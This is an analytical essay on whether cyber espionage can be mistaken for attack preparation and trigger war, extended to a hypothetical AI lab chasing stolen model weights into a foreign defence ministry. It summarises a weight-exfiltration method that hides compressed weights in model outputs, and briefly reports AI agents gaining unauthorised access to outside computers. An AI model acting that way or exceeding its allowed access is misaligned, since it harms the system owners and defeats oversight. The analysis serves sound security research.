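| Path | How leaders see the intrusion | What they do | When it is more likely |
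|---|---|---|---|
| **Inadvertent escalation** | A serious threat | Use force because of the intrusion | The rivals understand little of each other's cyber operations and have no quick way to ask |
| **Deliberate escalation** | Serious but tolerable | Use force because they also want a military advantage or want to show resolve | The target is militarily stronger, has few other adversaries in cyberspace, or has a lot at stake |
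| **Dismissal as bluster** | Not a serious threat | Hold back | The target is good at identifying intruders and expelling them |
| **Restraint for other reasons** | A serious threat | Hold back because a war would cost too much or achieve too little | The target is weaker, has several adversaries, or has little at stake |

The intrusion itself causes the violence only on the first path. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, whom Buchanan and Cunningham cite, doubts that new technology often forces leaders to act in this way. She thinks it more often speeds up pressures that come from a state's policy or military doctrine. Historians might struggle to tell the first two paths apart, because a government that wanted to fight anyway could give the implant as its reason.

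There is some survey evidence for dismissal. Americans were less willing to support retaliation for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. But they were judging attacks that had already happened, while a minister who finds an implant is worried about an attack that may still come. On the fourth path, doubt about the intruder's purpose can favor restraint, because moderate politicians can use it to argue against colleagues who want to strike.

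### Pressures towards force

Buchanan and Cunningham describe four mechanisms that could push leaders toward using force. One is fear of a military disadvantage. A weak state might lose the forces it needs to avoid defeat, and a strong one might lose the advanced systems it counts on for a decisive victory. Either could decide to fight while its networks still work.

In a crisis, leaders may also assume hostile intent. The adversary's behaviour has already helped to cause the crisis, so an implant seems to confirm their suspicions, and they may even take it as a sign that a conventional attack is coming. The intruder can do little to reassure them. It will lose its access if it admits which networks it has entered, and a promise only to spy is hard to believe when the same access could be used for an attack.

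The other two mechanisms are emotion, particularly anger, and the uneven spread of expertise, which can leave senior officials alarmed by something specialists consider routine. Better briefing might help with both, but it would help less with the fear of military disadvantage, which can influence even a calm and well-advised leader.

### What American and Chinese documents show

Obama's 2012 directive required presidential approval for operations with "significant consequences", which included "significant responsive actions against the United States". The rule covered spying too, so American officials evidently thought that another government might retaliate for espionage. Officials were more confident under Trump, when Cyber Command argued that its operations against adversaries would not provoke retaliation above the threshold of armed conflict.

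Buchanan and Cunningham question where that confidence came from. Adversaries may have held back because American forces were much stronger, not because they found the intrusions tolerable. If so, China's restraint could weaken as its forces catch up, even if American hackers behave as before.

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, by scholars at China's Academy of Military Science, says that cyber surveillance and cyber attack work on "essentially identical" principles, and that an operator can turn one into the other by pressing a key. Yet it also says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to set off a crisis or a war, and does not explain how the two judgements are compatible. In 2016 an unnamed expert at the academy recommended planting backdoors and logic bombs in peacetime to deter adversaries. The expert warned against attacks that were too weak or too strong, but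 did not mention that an adversary might mistake spying for attack preparation.

Some Chinese scholars had considered the risk of escalation and thought it small. Liu Yangyue of the National University of Defense Technology argued from past incidents that states do not inevitably assume the worst when they suffer a cyber attack. At least one article, by Ariel Levite and Lyu Jinghua in the journal *China Military Science*, explicitly warned that others might misinterpret the monitoring of networks as an attack or preparation for one. Lyu is a former Chinese colonel, but Levite works at an American think tank, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese planners believed.

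Buchanan and Cunningham think the planners' silence more likely means that they had not noticed the danger than that they had weighed and dismissed it, though they admit that their Chinese sources are older, scarcer and less authoritative than their American ones. They conclude that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed", but that their findings do not prove it likely. They chose a crisis between the United States and China because they expected the risk to be clearest there. The evidence is inconclusive even in that case, so there is little reason to assume a large risk between states with less to fear from each other.

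### Solar Sunrise

The 1998 false alarm that investigators called Solar Sunrise shows how far a misreading can go before anyone uses force. That February, the United States was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had barred weapons inspectors from several sites. American military action looked imminent, according to the National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified government documents. Meanwhile, someone was breaking into unclassified military computers. By 25 February, investigators knew of at least 11 compromised systems. The intrusions came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the very few gateways into Iraq.

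John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton early on that the Solar Sunrise intrusions might be the first shots of a genuine cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion*, a memo sent to field offices on 18 February 1998, said that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department.

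Hamre's own account a month later was calmer. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes him as saying that after about a week officials were convinced it was "probably hackers", but could not be sure because of the foreign connection. The Pentagon still set up a crisis team and worked in 24-hour shifts. The culprits turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, directed by an Israeli teenager. One of the boys said he had done it for "the power". Accounts differ on whether others took part.

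The officials still had good reason to worry about the deployment. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that the boys had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to send forces abroad.

Even so, the United States did not use force against Iraq over the intrusions. Buchanan and Cunningham put less weight on this restraint because they think officials were not under the time pressure of a major crisis. Officials were surely under some pressure, since marines were on their way to the Gulf. But the United States was far stronger than Iraq and was the side preparing to attack, so it could take three weeks to investigate. An Iraqi official who found American intruders in Iraq's air defence network that month would have had much less time to investigate and a better reason to think an attack was coming.

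Solar Sunrise also shows how a third party can cause trouble between two states already close to war. Liu, who was otherwise not very worried about escalation, used the case to argue that an outsider's intrusion, discovered by chance during a military operation, could set off a crisis that nobody intended.

### Nuclear command systems

A misunderstanding would do the most harm if it involved nuclear command systems, which include the sensors that warn of an attack, the communications that carry orders and the intelligence that leaders need to decide. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explains why spying on these systems is so risky. He points out that a state has a purely defensive reason to do it, which is to learn whether its rival is preparing to launch. Satellites cannot watch one place continuously, but an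 implant might report on the rival's forces all day.

If the rival finds the implant, it has reason to fear that the intruder may be about to disable the system, and nobody can quickly rule that out. Even if the rival is certain that the intruder is only spying, the stolen data might reveal where its mobile missiles are, and its enemy could then destroy them. A state rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but when it finds a spy in its command network, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed. Correctly identifying the intrusion as espionage therefore might not calm the commander of a small missile force, although it would calm a power company.

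A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons might use a few of them to terrify the other side into backing down. More probably, it would disperse its missiles or issue threats, which would make nuclear use more likely later. Acton thinks China and Russia are the most likely to fear losing their weapons. The United States is more confident that its weapons would survive, but it might take an intrusion into its early-warning system as the prelude to a nuclear strike. Its 2018 nuclear policy kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

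A government could mistake an accident for an attack on its nuclear command systems. Some American command systems support both nuclear and conventional operations, so an intruder interested only in conventional forces could end up in a nuclear network. Malicious code could also spread there from other systems. A skilled attack might leave no sign until a launch order failed, so a nervous government could believe it was under attack without any evidence, or blame hackers for a worn-out component.

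Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for an entire nuclear force fanciful. Nuclear states probably have several ways to send orders, so an attack could at most delay a launch. But his argument depends on what the target believes, and he has less evidence about that. He cites Chinese analysts who worry about cyber intrusions into nuclear command systems and Russian experts who disagree about them, but no case in which a government found a spy in one.

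Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that some parts of a nuclear network matter much more than others. Modern states have many overlapping sensors, so losing one to hackers changes little. The centres that process the sensors' data are fewer and often serve conventional forces too, which makes them attractive targets in a conventional war. Command posts are the hardest to break into and the most dangerous to attack, because there are few of them. She worries most about intruders who alter data, since operators who catch one false reading may stop trusting all the others.

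Schneider also complains that too much writing on this subject rests on unfounded hypotheses about how leaders would respond, though her own ranking of the dangers is largely theoretical too. The experience she cites is mildly encouraging, since people have so far tended to be very cautious about acting on nuclear false alarms.

### Lindsay's objections

Jon Lindsay shares some of the concern about nuclear systems, warning in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that offensive cyber operations against them could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. He disagrees with Buchanan about intrusions in general. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, he accepts that states have strong reasons to break in and that targets struggle to tell collection from disruption, but he calls it "a logical leap" to go from there to war.

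Buchanan assumes that higher stakes bring more urgency and fear. Lindsay replies that they can also make backing down attractive. If the target learns from an implant that the intruder would have a decisive advantage in a war, or cares more about the dispute, it knows that it would probably lose and may prefer to make concessions. Buchanan and Cunningham expect this same fear of military disadvantage to push leaders towards force. Its effect depends on whether the target thinks it can still escape the disadvantage. Fear favours force if an immediate strike would save the command network, but a deal if the network is already lost.

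Lindsay's second objection builds on his point that an intruder loses its spying methods if an attack fails. If most intruders would therefore rather protect their access than attack, a target should start by assuming that an attack is unlikely, and the difficulty of telling spies from attackers matters less.

Lindsay also thinks that contests between spies can inform both sides. During the Cold War, American and Soviet intelligence services tried to penetrate and stop each other, and each learned what the other cared about and where it would resist. Brendan Green and Austin Long found that the Soviets, by detecting American efforts to target their nuclear forces, came to better understand their own strategic disadvantages. Lindsay suggests that avoiding war may require tolerating a good deal of low-level conflict. The Soviet example supports him only in part, because accurate information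 can also alarm a government, as when it discovers how exposed its missiles are.

Lindsay's most direct evidence is the restraint of governments that suffered disruptive attacks or large espionage campaigns. They did nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly. He thinks states choose cyber operations largely because they want to compete without fighting. He cites early war games by Jacquelyn Schneider in which American officials and officers avoided cyber operations at the start of a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later in the crisis because conventional weapons seemed more effective. The first finding counts slightly against his argument, since players who think their own cyber operations are provocative might react strongly to someone else's.

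The first chapter of Buchanan's book opens with an American U-2 spy plane that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis. Lindsay observes that the incident might have started a world war but did not. One lucky escape is weak evidence of how likely escalation is. Lindsay also makes a broader and fairer complaint that research on cyber security has explained how escalation could happen much better than how likely it is, or under what conditions.

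### Buchanan's reply

In his response in the roundtable, Buchanan calls the evidence mixed. He agreed in January 2018 that no state had ever answered a cyber attack with a physical strike. But in May 2019, shortly after stopping an attempted cyber attack, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. This case gives his theory little support, because the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, and Israel did not claim to be unsure what the hackers wanted.

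Buchanan mainly argues that officials often think about espionage in military terms, as they did in Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze. He is glad that neither led to conflict but doubts that this luck will last, especially if officials discover an intrusion during a crisis, when leaders may be less restrained. Perceptions also change with governments, so one president's restraint does not guarantee the next's. Buchanan thought the Obama administration had been more reserved than Trump's would be.

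Lindsay and Buchanan are each right about a different set of cases. Lindsay relies mostly on evidence from peacetime and from disputes in which neither side was close to war, while Buchanan's argument is about the rare exceptions. Most intrusions are therefore probably as safe as Lindsay thinks. There is hardly any record of intrusions into vital networks during a crisis, so the fear that one could go badly is largely untested.

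### A war game about nuclear command

Researchers can partly make up for the missing record by studying how people respond to simulated crises. Few studies appear to have directly tested responses to an intrusion of unclear purpose. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) comes close to such a test with a war game about threats to nuclear command systems. The 580 players, in 115 teams, included officials, military officers, academics and students, and 71% were American.

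Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave some teams a way to attack the neighbour's nuclear command system and told others that the neighbour could attack theirs. A third group got both the means of attack and the warning, and a fourth got neither. Either side's attack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

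| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its cyber access, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the neighbour's system only** | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| **Access and a vulnerability of its own** | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| **A vulnerability only** | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| **Neither** | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the teams that knew only that their own system was vulnerable did not strike first, although theory had predicted they would be the most tempted to. When asked how the vulnerability had affected them, 60% of the players on these teams in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Several said this was because they were not sure their weapons would work. A state would not have that reason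 to hold back if it were worried about one compromised network but the rest of its forces were intact.

Some vulnerable teams instead took the dangerous step of giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or handing the decision to an automatic system, so that an attack on the command system could not prevent retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if such an attack succeeded, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under those orders, a commander who mistook a broken link for a cyber attack could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone.

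Teams with access to the neighbour's system were bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyber attack on its command system. Just over 30% of the teams without such access included one anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. This suggests that an intruder able to disable a nuclear command system might well do so once a war had begun.

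The game cannot show how often leaders misread intrusions, because the researchers told the vulnerable teams what the neighbour could do, so no team had to decide whether an implant was meant for spying. The sample was also small. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% is roughly six teams. In addition, no opponent reacted to the teams' plans. The finding that no vulnerable team struck first is more persuasive, because the researchers deliberately made the threat more severe than a real one would probably be.

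### When the law would permit force

International law gives the minister in the earlier example very little legal basis for a strike. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another but lets them defend themselves against an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Michael Schmitt, is the best-known attempt to apply these rules to computer networks. A group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It is not a treaty, and governments are free to disagree with it.

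In the experts' view, a cyber operation is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional armed attack, for example if it kills people or does serious physical damage. Gathering intelligence and stealing data do not qualify. Peacetime espionage does not in itself break international law, but the way a state carries it out may, for instance by damaging the systems it enters. The target can protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, but it cannot lawfully respond to espionage alone with force.

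An implant that could cause a deadly attack is a harder case. The experts accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before defending itself. Most of them would let it act when an adversary has decided to launch an armed attack and the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. An implant that waits for a command does not meet this test on its own, because it gives the intruder the ability to attack but does not show a decision to do so, just as a state may not bomb its neighbour simply for buying missiles. But if a logic bomb will go off under conditions that are likely to arise, the attack may already be imminent, since nobody needs to give another order.

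Force must also be necessary. If the ministry could reliably stop the attack by removing the implant, it would have no right to fire a missile at the hackers. The minister has no lawful case for force, because the implant in the command network has damaged nothing in eleven months and there is no evidence of an order to attack. The case would be much stronger if intelligence showed that the intruder's government had ordered a deadly attack for that night, and if the technicians could not clean the network in time.

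The Tallinn experts would judge the minister's decision by whether it was reasonable given what the ministry knew, which might excuse an honest mistake. The International Court of Justice was stricter in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, which held that necessity is an objective requirement and leaves a government no discretion. Cartwright's lexicon was looser than either, because it let American forces infer hostile intent from what a piece of code could do. By the experts' reasoning, such code does not show that the adversary has decided to use it, so a commander using the lexicon could infer hostile intent before the law permitted a strike.

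## What a lab would do to follow stolen weights into a state network

There seems to be no public case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier AI model, or of a lab breaking into a foreign network to get them back. RAND, an American research institute, calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. A lab following its weights into a foreign defence ministry is a hypothetical case, but parts of it have happened separately. Thieves have taken other secrets from AI companies, and the NSA has found victims' data on the machines of the Chinese hackers who stole it.

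### What is on record

The leading labs probably could not stop a capable government from taking their weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report on security reviews of the two companies. The reviews put both at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting weights. A lab at the third level can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic disputes how the reviews describe it and says RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report in August 2026 put state attackers who use previously unknown flaws outside the scope of its safeguards.

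The known thefts involved secrets other than model weights. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential information, some of it about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. In August 2026 a judge found that the evidence supported his conviction for stealing trade secrets but threw out seven counts of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. A lab with only network traces would find it even harder to connect a theft to a state than prosecutors did with a named defendant and an 11-day trial.

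In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how its technologies were designed. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder apparently did not get algorithms or training data. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They did not take its weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

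The public response to Ding's theft came from the US government, which prosecuted him and later sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Labs' models have broken into other organisations' computers, but apparently by accident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that an agent from OpenAI had hacked it. One of its founders said publicly that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests, after a setup mistake left them connected to the internet. These incidents suggest that a lab's models could carry out part of a pursuit, but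 they are not evidence that a lab would choose to.

Labs are also hiring people who would know how such an operation works. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, with the stated purpose of keeping spies out.

### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models, which is easy to confuse with stealing their weights. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies sent millions of requests to American models, often through resellers and proxies that hid who was asking,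 and collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

News reports called this theft, as in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft of trade secrets* (2026). Anthropic made similar accusations that month against Moonshot, DeepSeek and others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). But a company that distils a model collects a large number of its answers and trains a new model on them. The new model has its own weights, and the company never holds the original's.

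After distillation, a lab has no stolen file to look for. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. If Anthropic broke in and deleted Kimi-K3, it would be destroying Moonshot's own model, even if Moonshot obtained the training data improperly. The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts on their own systems, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information with one another.

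### The stages of pursuit

Suppose instead that a lab discovers someone has copied the weights of its newest unreleased model, and the trail leads towards a foreign defence ministry. The ministry would be a plausible destination. The Cipher Brief opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen unreleased models could strengthen China's military.

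Pursuit here means the lab's attempt to trace, find, confirm or delete its weights on someone else's systems. The lab could stop after any stage in the table, and it might watch the thieves before or instead of deleting anything.

| Stage | The lab's purpose | What the target would see | Readings that remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracing from the lab's own logs** | Learn what the thieves took, when, and where they sent it | Nothing | None, since nobody has entered its network |
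| **Entering relay machines** | Find where the files went next | Perhaps nothing, or signs that someone is watching a machine its hackers use | A rival spying on its hackers or planning to disrupt them, a criminal, a victim investigating |
| **Entering the final network** (first threshold) | Reach the place where the thieves keep the weights | Stolen passwords in use, odd logins, perhaps an implant | Espionage, attack preparation, defensive intrusion |
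| **Searching for model files and AI computing** | Find the copy and the machines that run it | Someone looking through storage systems and clusters of AI chips | Theft of the target's own AI, a survey of military systems for a later attack, pursuit |
| **Confirming a match** | Make sure the file is the lab's model | Someone reading or copying part of a model, or sending it strange questions | Theft of AI, a search for weaknesses in a military model, pursuit |
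| **Deleting or corrupting copies** (second threshold) | Stop the thieves from using the model | Missing files, failed jobs or a model that gives wrong answers | Sabotage of military AI, the start of a larger attack, a lab destroying its own model |
| **Staying to watch** | Learn whether the thieves restore or move the model | An implant that stays in contact but takes little | Espionage, attack preparation, pursuit |

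How far the lab can get with its own logs depends on how the thieves took the weights. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, discusses routes ranging from bribing or planting insiders to tampering with suppliers. An insider who walks out with a disk leaves no network trail. The logs may also have gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to a commentary on the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

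Even a theft over the network may leave a confusing trail. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider thieves who have broken into a server that runs a model for the public. The thieves hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers and send them to customer accounts they control. The time this takes is the model's compressed size divided by the amount of data the thieves can hide each day. Under the paper's assumptions for an ordinary service with text and images, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or about 3.6 terabytes, would take about 118 days without compression. If the thieves first compressed the model to one thirty-second of its size, it would take less than four days.

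Compression also makes the thieves much less likely to be caught in the act. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the lab has about an 11% chance of noticing the slow theft before it is complete and less than a 0.5% chance of noticing the fast one. Brown and colleagues call compression to a thirty-second of the original size extreme, but in their experiments a small model compressed to a sixteenth lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test after some retraining. So the lab would probably begin its pursuit when the thieves already had a full copy, and its logs might link the theft to thousands of customer accounts rather than to a foreign ministry.

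To trace the files further, the lab needs information from the machines through which the thieves passed them. It could ask the owners or the police for records, which involves no intrusion. If it breaks in, it may be intruding on somebody who had nothing to do with the theft, such as a small company in a third country whose server the thieves had taken over. The owner might find two intruders at once and not know that one was chasing the other. The NSA also began by breaking into relay machines, from which it watched the Chinese operators using them.

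Once inside the ministry's network, the lab has to learn where the ministry keeps large files and which machines have the chips to run a big model. Those machines might also analyse satellite photographs or plan the movement of supplies, so the lab would learn what the ministry uses AI for, who administers it and what it depends on, even if it wanted only to find its own weights.

### Two thresholds

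The first threshold is the edge of the government or military network. A lab that crosses it is intruding on a state system, whatever its purpose. Breaking into a relay machine along the way is also an intrusion, and companies may not legally hack back, but relay machines often belong to private owners. Once the lab enters the state network, the victim is a government with armed forces and intelligence services.

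The lab may not notice when it enters a state network. Cozy Bear's hackers worked from a university building, and a ministry could rent its computing from a commercial company. An investigator who thought she was on a start-up's server might already be in a military system. The lab could reduce this risk by stopping whenever it did not know who owned the next machine, but thieves have good reason to hide who owns the machines they use, so the rule would end many pursuits early.

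The lab crosses the second threshold when it deletes or corrupts files. Until then, it has only collected information, which is cyber espionage in the technical sense. Deleting the model is a cyber attack because it destroys data on the target's systems and stops whatever depended on it. This is true even though the lab trained the model and the ministry stole it, since the damage is the same as if the files had been the ministry's own.

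Losing some files would normally still fall far short of an armed attack under the *Tallinn Manual*'s standard. The effects of corrupting the stolen weights are harder to contain than those of deleting them. A lab might prefer corruption because the thieves could use the damaged model for weeks without noticing. But if the ministry relied on the model to sort warnings or route supplies, the errors would affect military decisions.

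A lab could also cross the second threshold by accident. A heavy search could overload a storage system or interrupt a job, much as scanning can disrupt an industrial control network.

### Recognising a stolen model

Before deleting anything, the lab would want to confirm that the model it had found was its own. If the thieves kept an exact copy, comparing the files would confirm this. If they have trained it further, every weight may have changed slightly, but the lab can still compare the weights with its own, which they would resemble more closely than those of a model someone else trained from scratch.

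A forensic watermark can add information about where the copy came from. This is a faint pattern that the lab hides in the weights before any theft. Brown and colleagues tested one that works as follows:

1. The lab writes a 128-bit message that records the exact time and the origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server. It encodes the message with extra bits, so that it can repair some errors later.
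2. It picks weights at random within one layer of the model and spreads the coded bits across them.
3. It changes each chosen weight by a tiny amount, 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million chosen weights, each change would be 0.6% of the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the pattern so that it does not lie in the direction in which further training would most readily push the weights. Later training then disturbs it less.

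The lab reads the message by looking up the same weights in the suspect copy and decoding them. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one AI chip, so a lab could easily give every server a differently marked copy. It could then use a recovered message to identify which server the weights were stolen from and roughly when, check that server's logs from the period, and fix the weakness the thieves used.

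The watermark held up well in the one test Brown and colleagues ran. They trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens at a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Fewer than 3% of the coded bits came out wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message without error. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. They also trained the model far less than they did when demonstrating their own method of theft. There, they compressed a model, which altered its weights, and then restored the small compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A thief who used this method would therefore disturb the watermark much more than their test did, perhaps without knowing it was there.

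Reading this watermark requires the weights, or at least the marked layer. The lab can get them without an intrusion if the thieves publish the model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) proposes a watermark for companies that license copies of their weights, and assumes that an owner can obtain a suspect copy through a court order or on the grey market. Either method might work against a company that had broken its licence. A court is unlikely to make a foreign defence ministry hand over a stolen model, and a copy for sale would show only that the model had leaked to the seller.

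Other tests need only the suspect model's answers. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that a lab could train its model to react to a secret phrase. If a thief offered the model to the public, the lab could type in the phrase and see whether it reacted. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses a similar idea for image classifiers. The owner sends a secret set of images to the suspect model and treats it as stolen if enough of the labels match. This worked in experiments, but the classifiers were small, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

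These tests fail if the thief lets no outsider query the model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A state that wanted the model for its armed forces or spies would have good reason to keep it on a closed network. Watermarks could therefore expose a thief who publishes or sells a model, but if the copy is inside a ministry, they would mostly help the lab after it had broken in. If the lab needed only one layer to confirm a match, they might at least reduce how much it had to take. Copying terabytes out of a military network would look very much like stealing the ministry's own AI.

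### Why deletion may achieve little

A thief can copy weights as easily as any other file. By the time the lab reaches the ministry's server, there may be a backup in another building, a copy at a defence contractor and a disk in a safe. If the lab deleted the copy on the server, the ministry could restore it from one of these within hours. The thieves may also have trained a new model on the stolen model's answers, and they would still have that model if they lost the original.

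Deleting one copy of the weights would also alert the ministry to the intrusion. Its technicians would search for the intruder, and its officials would move the remaining copies somewhere safer. The lab could then lose track of those copies, so it has an incentive to stay hidden until it has found as many as it can.

Finding no more copies would not prove that none exist. Suppose the lab has found one copy and thinks there is a 50% chance that the thieves kept another. If it then runs a search that would find such a copy 80% of the time, and finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 17%. To lower it to 5%, the lab would need a search that finds about 95% of such copies. But if the 20% of cases the search misses are those where the copy is offline, such as on a disk in a safe, no network search can lower the chance below about 17%.

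Deletion could still help the lab. A new model may be ahead of its competitors for only a few months, so delaying the thieves by several weeks would take away part of what they had gained. If the lab caught them before they had made backups, it might even recover the only stolen copy. But fast, compressed theft makes early detection unlikely, and a ministry that had stolen a frontier model would presumably not leave it on one machine for long.

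To be more certain, a lab would have to search the ministry's backup systems, then other ministries, military research institutes and their contractors. It would need lasting access to these networks, because a copy could turn up in one later. Yet most of them would never have held the stolen model, and their owners would find an intruder who had mapped their storage and computing, kept a way back in and taken almost nothing.

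## What the target could infer about the lab's intrusion

Suppose technicians find an intruder searching their defence ministry's AI servers and trace the connection to a foreign AI lab. The lab would have tried to hide its route, so this could take months, or they might never manage it. If they do, the minister knows where the intrusion came from but can still explain it in at least four ways:

1. A company is recovering its property. The lab is acting on its own account, looking for its stolen weights and perhaps planning to delete them.
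2. A state is spying behind a company. The lab's government is using the company's staff, tools or servers to collect secrets.
3. The intruder is preparing to sabotage the ministry's AI computing, meaning its models, the chips that run them, and their power and cooling.
4. The intruder is preparing to attack the wider military network, including the systems that carry orders.

In the last two cases the order presumably came from the lab's government, since a company has little reason to disable another country's armed forces. A real intrusion could mix these purposes. For example, a government might help a lab find its weights and keep whatever else turned up. But Bayes' rule works only with explanations that don't overlap, so each explanation here refers to the intruder's main purpose.

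### A narrow search and a wide one

In an invented example, the ministry's officials initially give recovery a probability of 20%, spying 50%, sabotage of AI computing 20% and a wider attack 10%. The technicians then report that the intruder has searched only AI servers and model files. The officials estimate how likely such a narrow search would be under each explanation. A lab would usually search this way, because it wants only its model (80%). Someone planning to sabotage AI computing often would too, but might also look at the cooling system (60%). A spy would be less likely to, because most of the military's secrets are elsewhere (30%). Someone preparing to disable the whole network would hardly ever ignore the rest of it (5%).

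Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.16, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.005, which add up to 0.435. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the new probabilities if the intruder had searched across the command systems instead, again with invented likelihoods.

| Reading | Before any evidence | Likelihood of a narrow search | After a narrow search | Likelihood of a search across command systems | After a search across command systems |
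|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company recovering its property** | 20% | 0.8 | 37% | 0.02 | 2% |
| **State spying behind a company** | 50% | 0.3 | 34% | 0.3 | 67% |
| **Sabotage of AI computing** | 20% | 0.6 | 28% | 0.05 | 4% |
| **Attack on the wider network** | 10% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.6 | 27% |

The narrow search nearly rules out a wider attack, and would do so even if the officials had started out much more worried. If they had put the probability of a wider attack at 40%, as they might in a crisis, and reduced the other readings in proportion, the narrow search would still lower it to about 7%. Attackers who knew this could begin with the AI servers to look harmless. But even if they did so often enough to raise the chance of a narrow search in a wider attack from 0.05 to 0.3, the probability of a wider attack would be only 7% with the original starting figures.

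The same search does little to distinguish a lab from a saboteur of AI computing, because both need to know where the models are and which machines run them. The probability of sabotage of AI computing rises from 20% to 28%, while the combined probability of the two hostile readings falls only from 30% to 29%. The officials therefore have a better idea of which systems are in danger but are hardly surer that the intruder is harmless. If the armed forces rely on those AI servers, sabotage could disrupt command even though the intruder never touched a command system.

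A lab that breaks in to recover its model may also do harm. If such a lab intends to delete the model, the chance that the intruder will destroy something rises from 50% to 66%.

After a search across command systems, the probability officials give to recovery as the motive drops to 2%, and the probability they give to a wider attack rises to 27%, or to 69% if they had started it at 40%. Spying is still the most likely explanation in the 27% case, since command systems are full of secrets. But a lab could also search this widely just to be thorough, because a backup of its model might be anywhere. Officials who knew this might raise the likelihood of such a search by a lab from 0.02 to 0.2, which would put recovery at 15% but still leave a wider attack at 23%.

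### What the target knows about the theft

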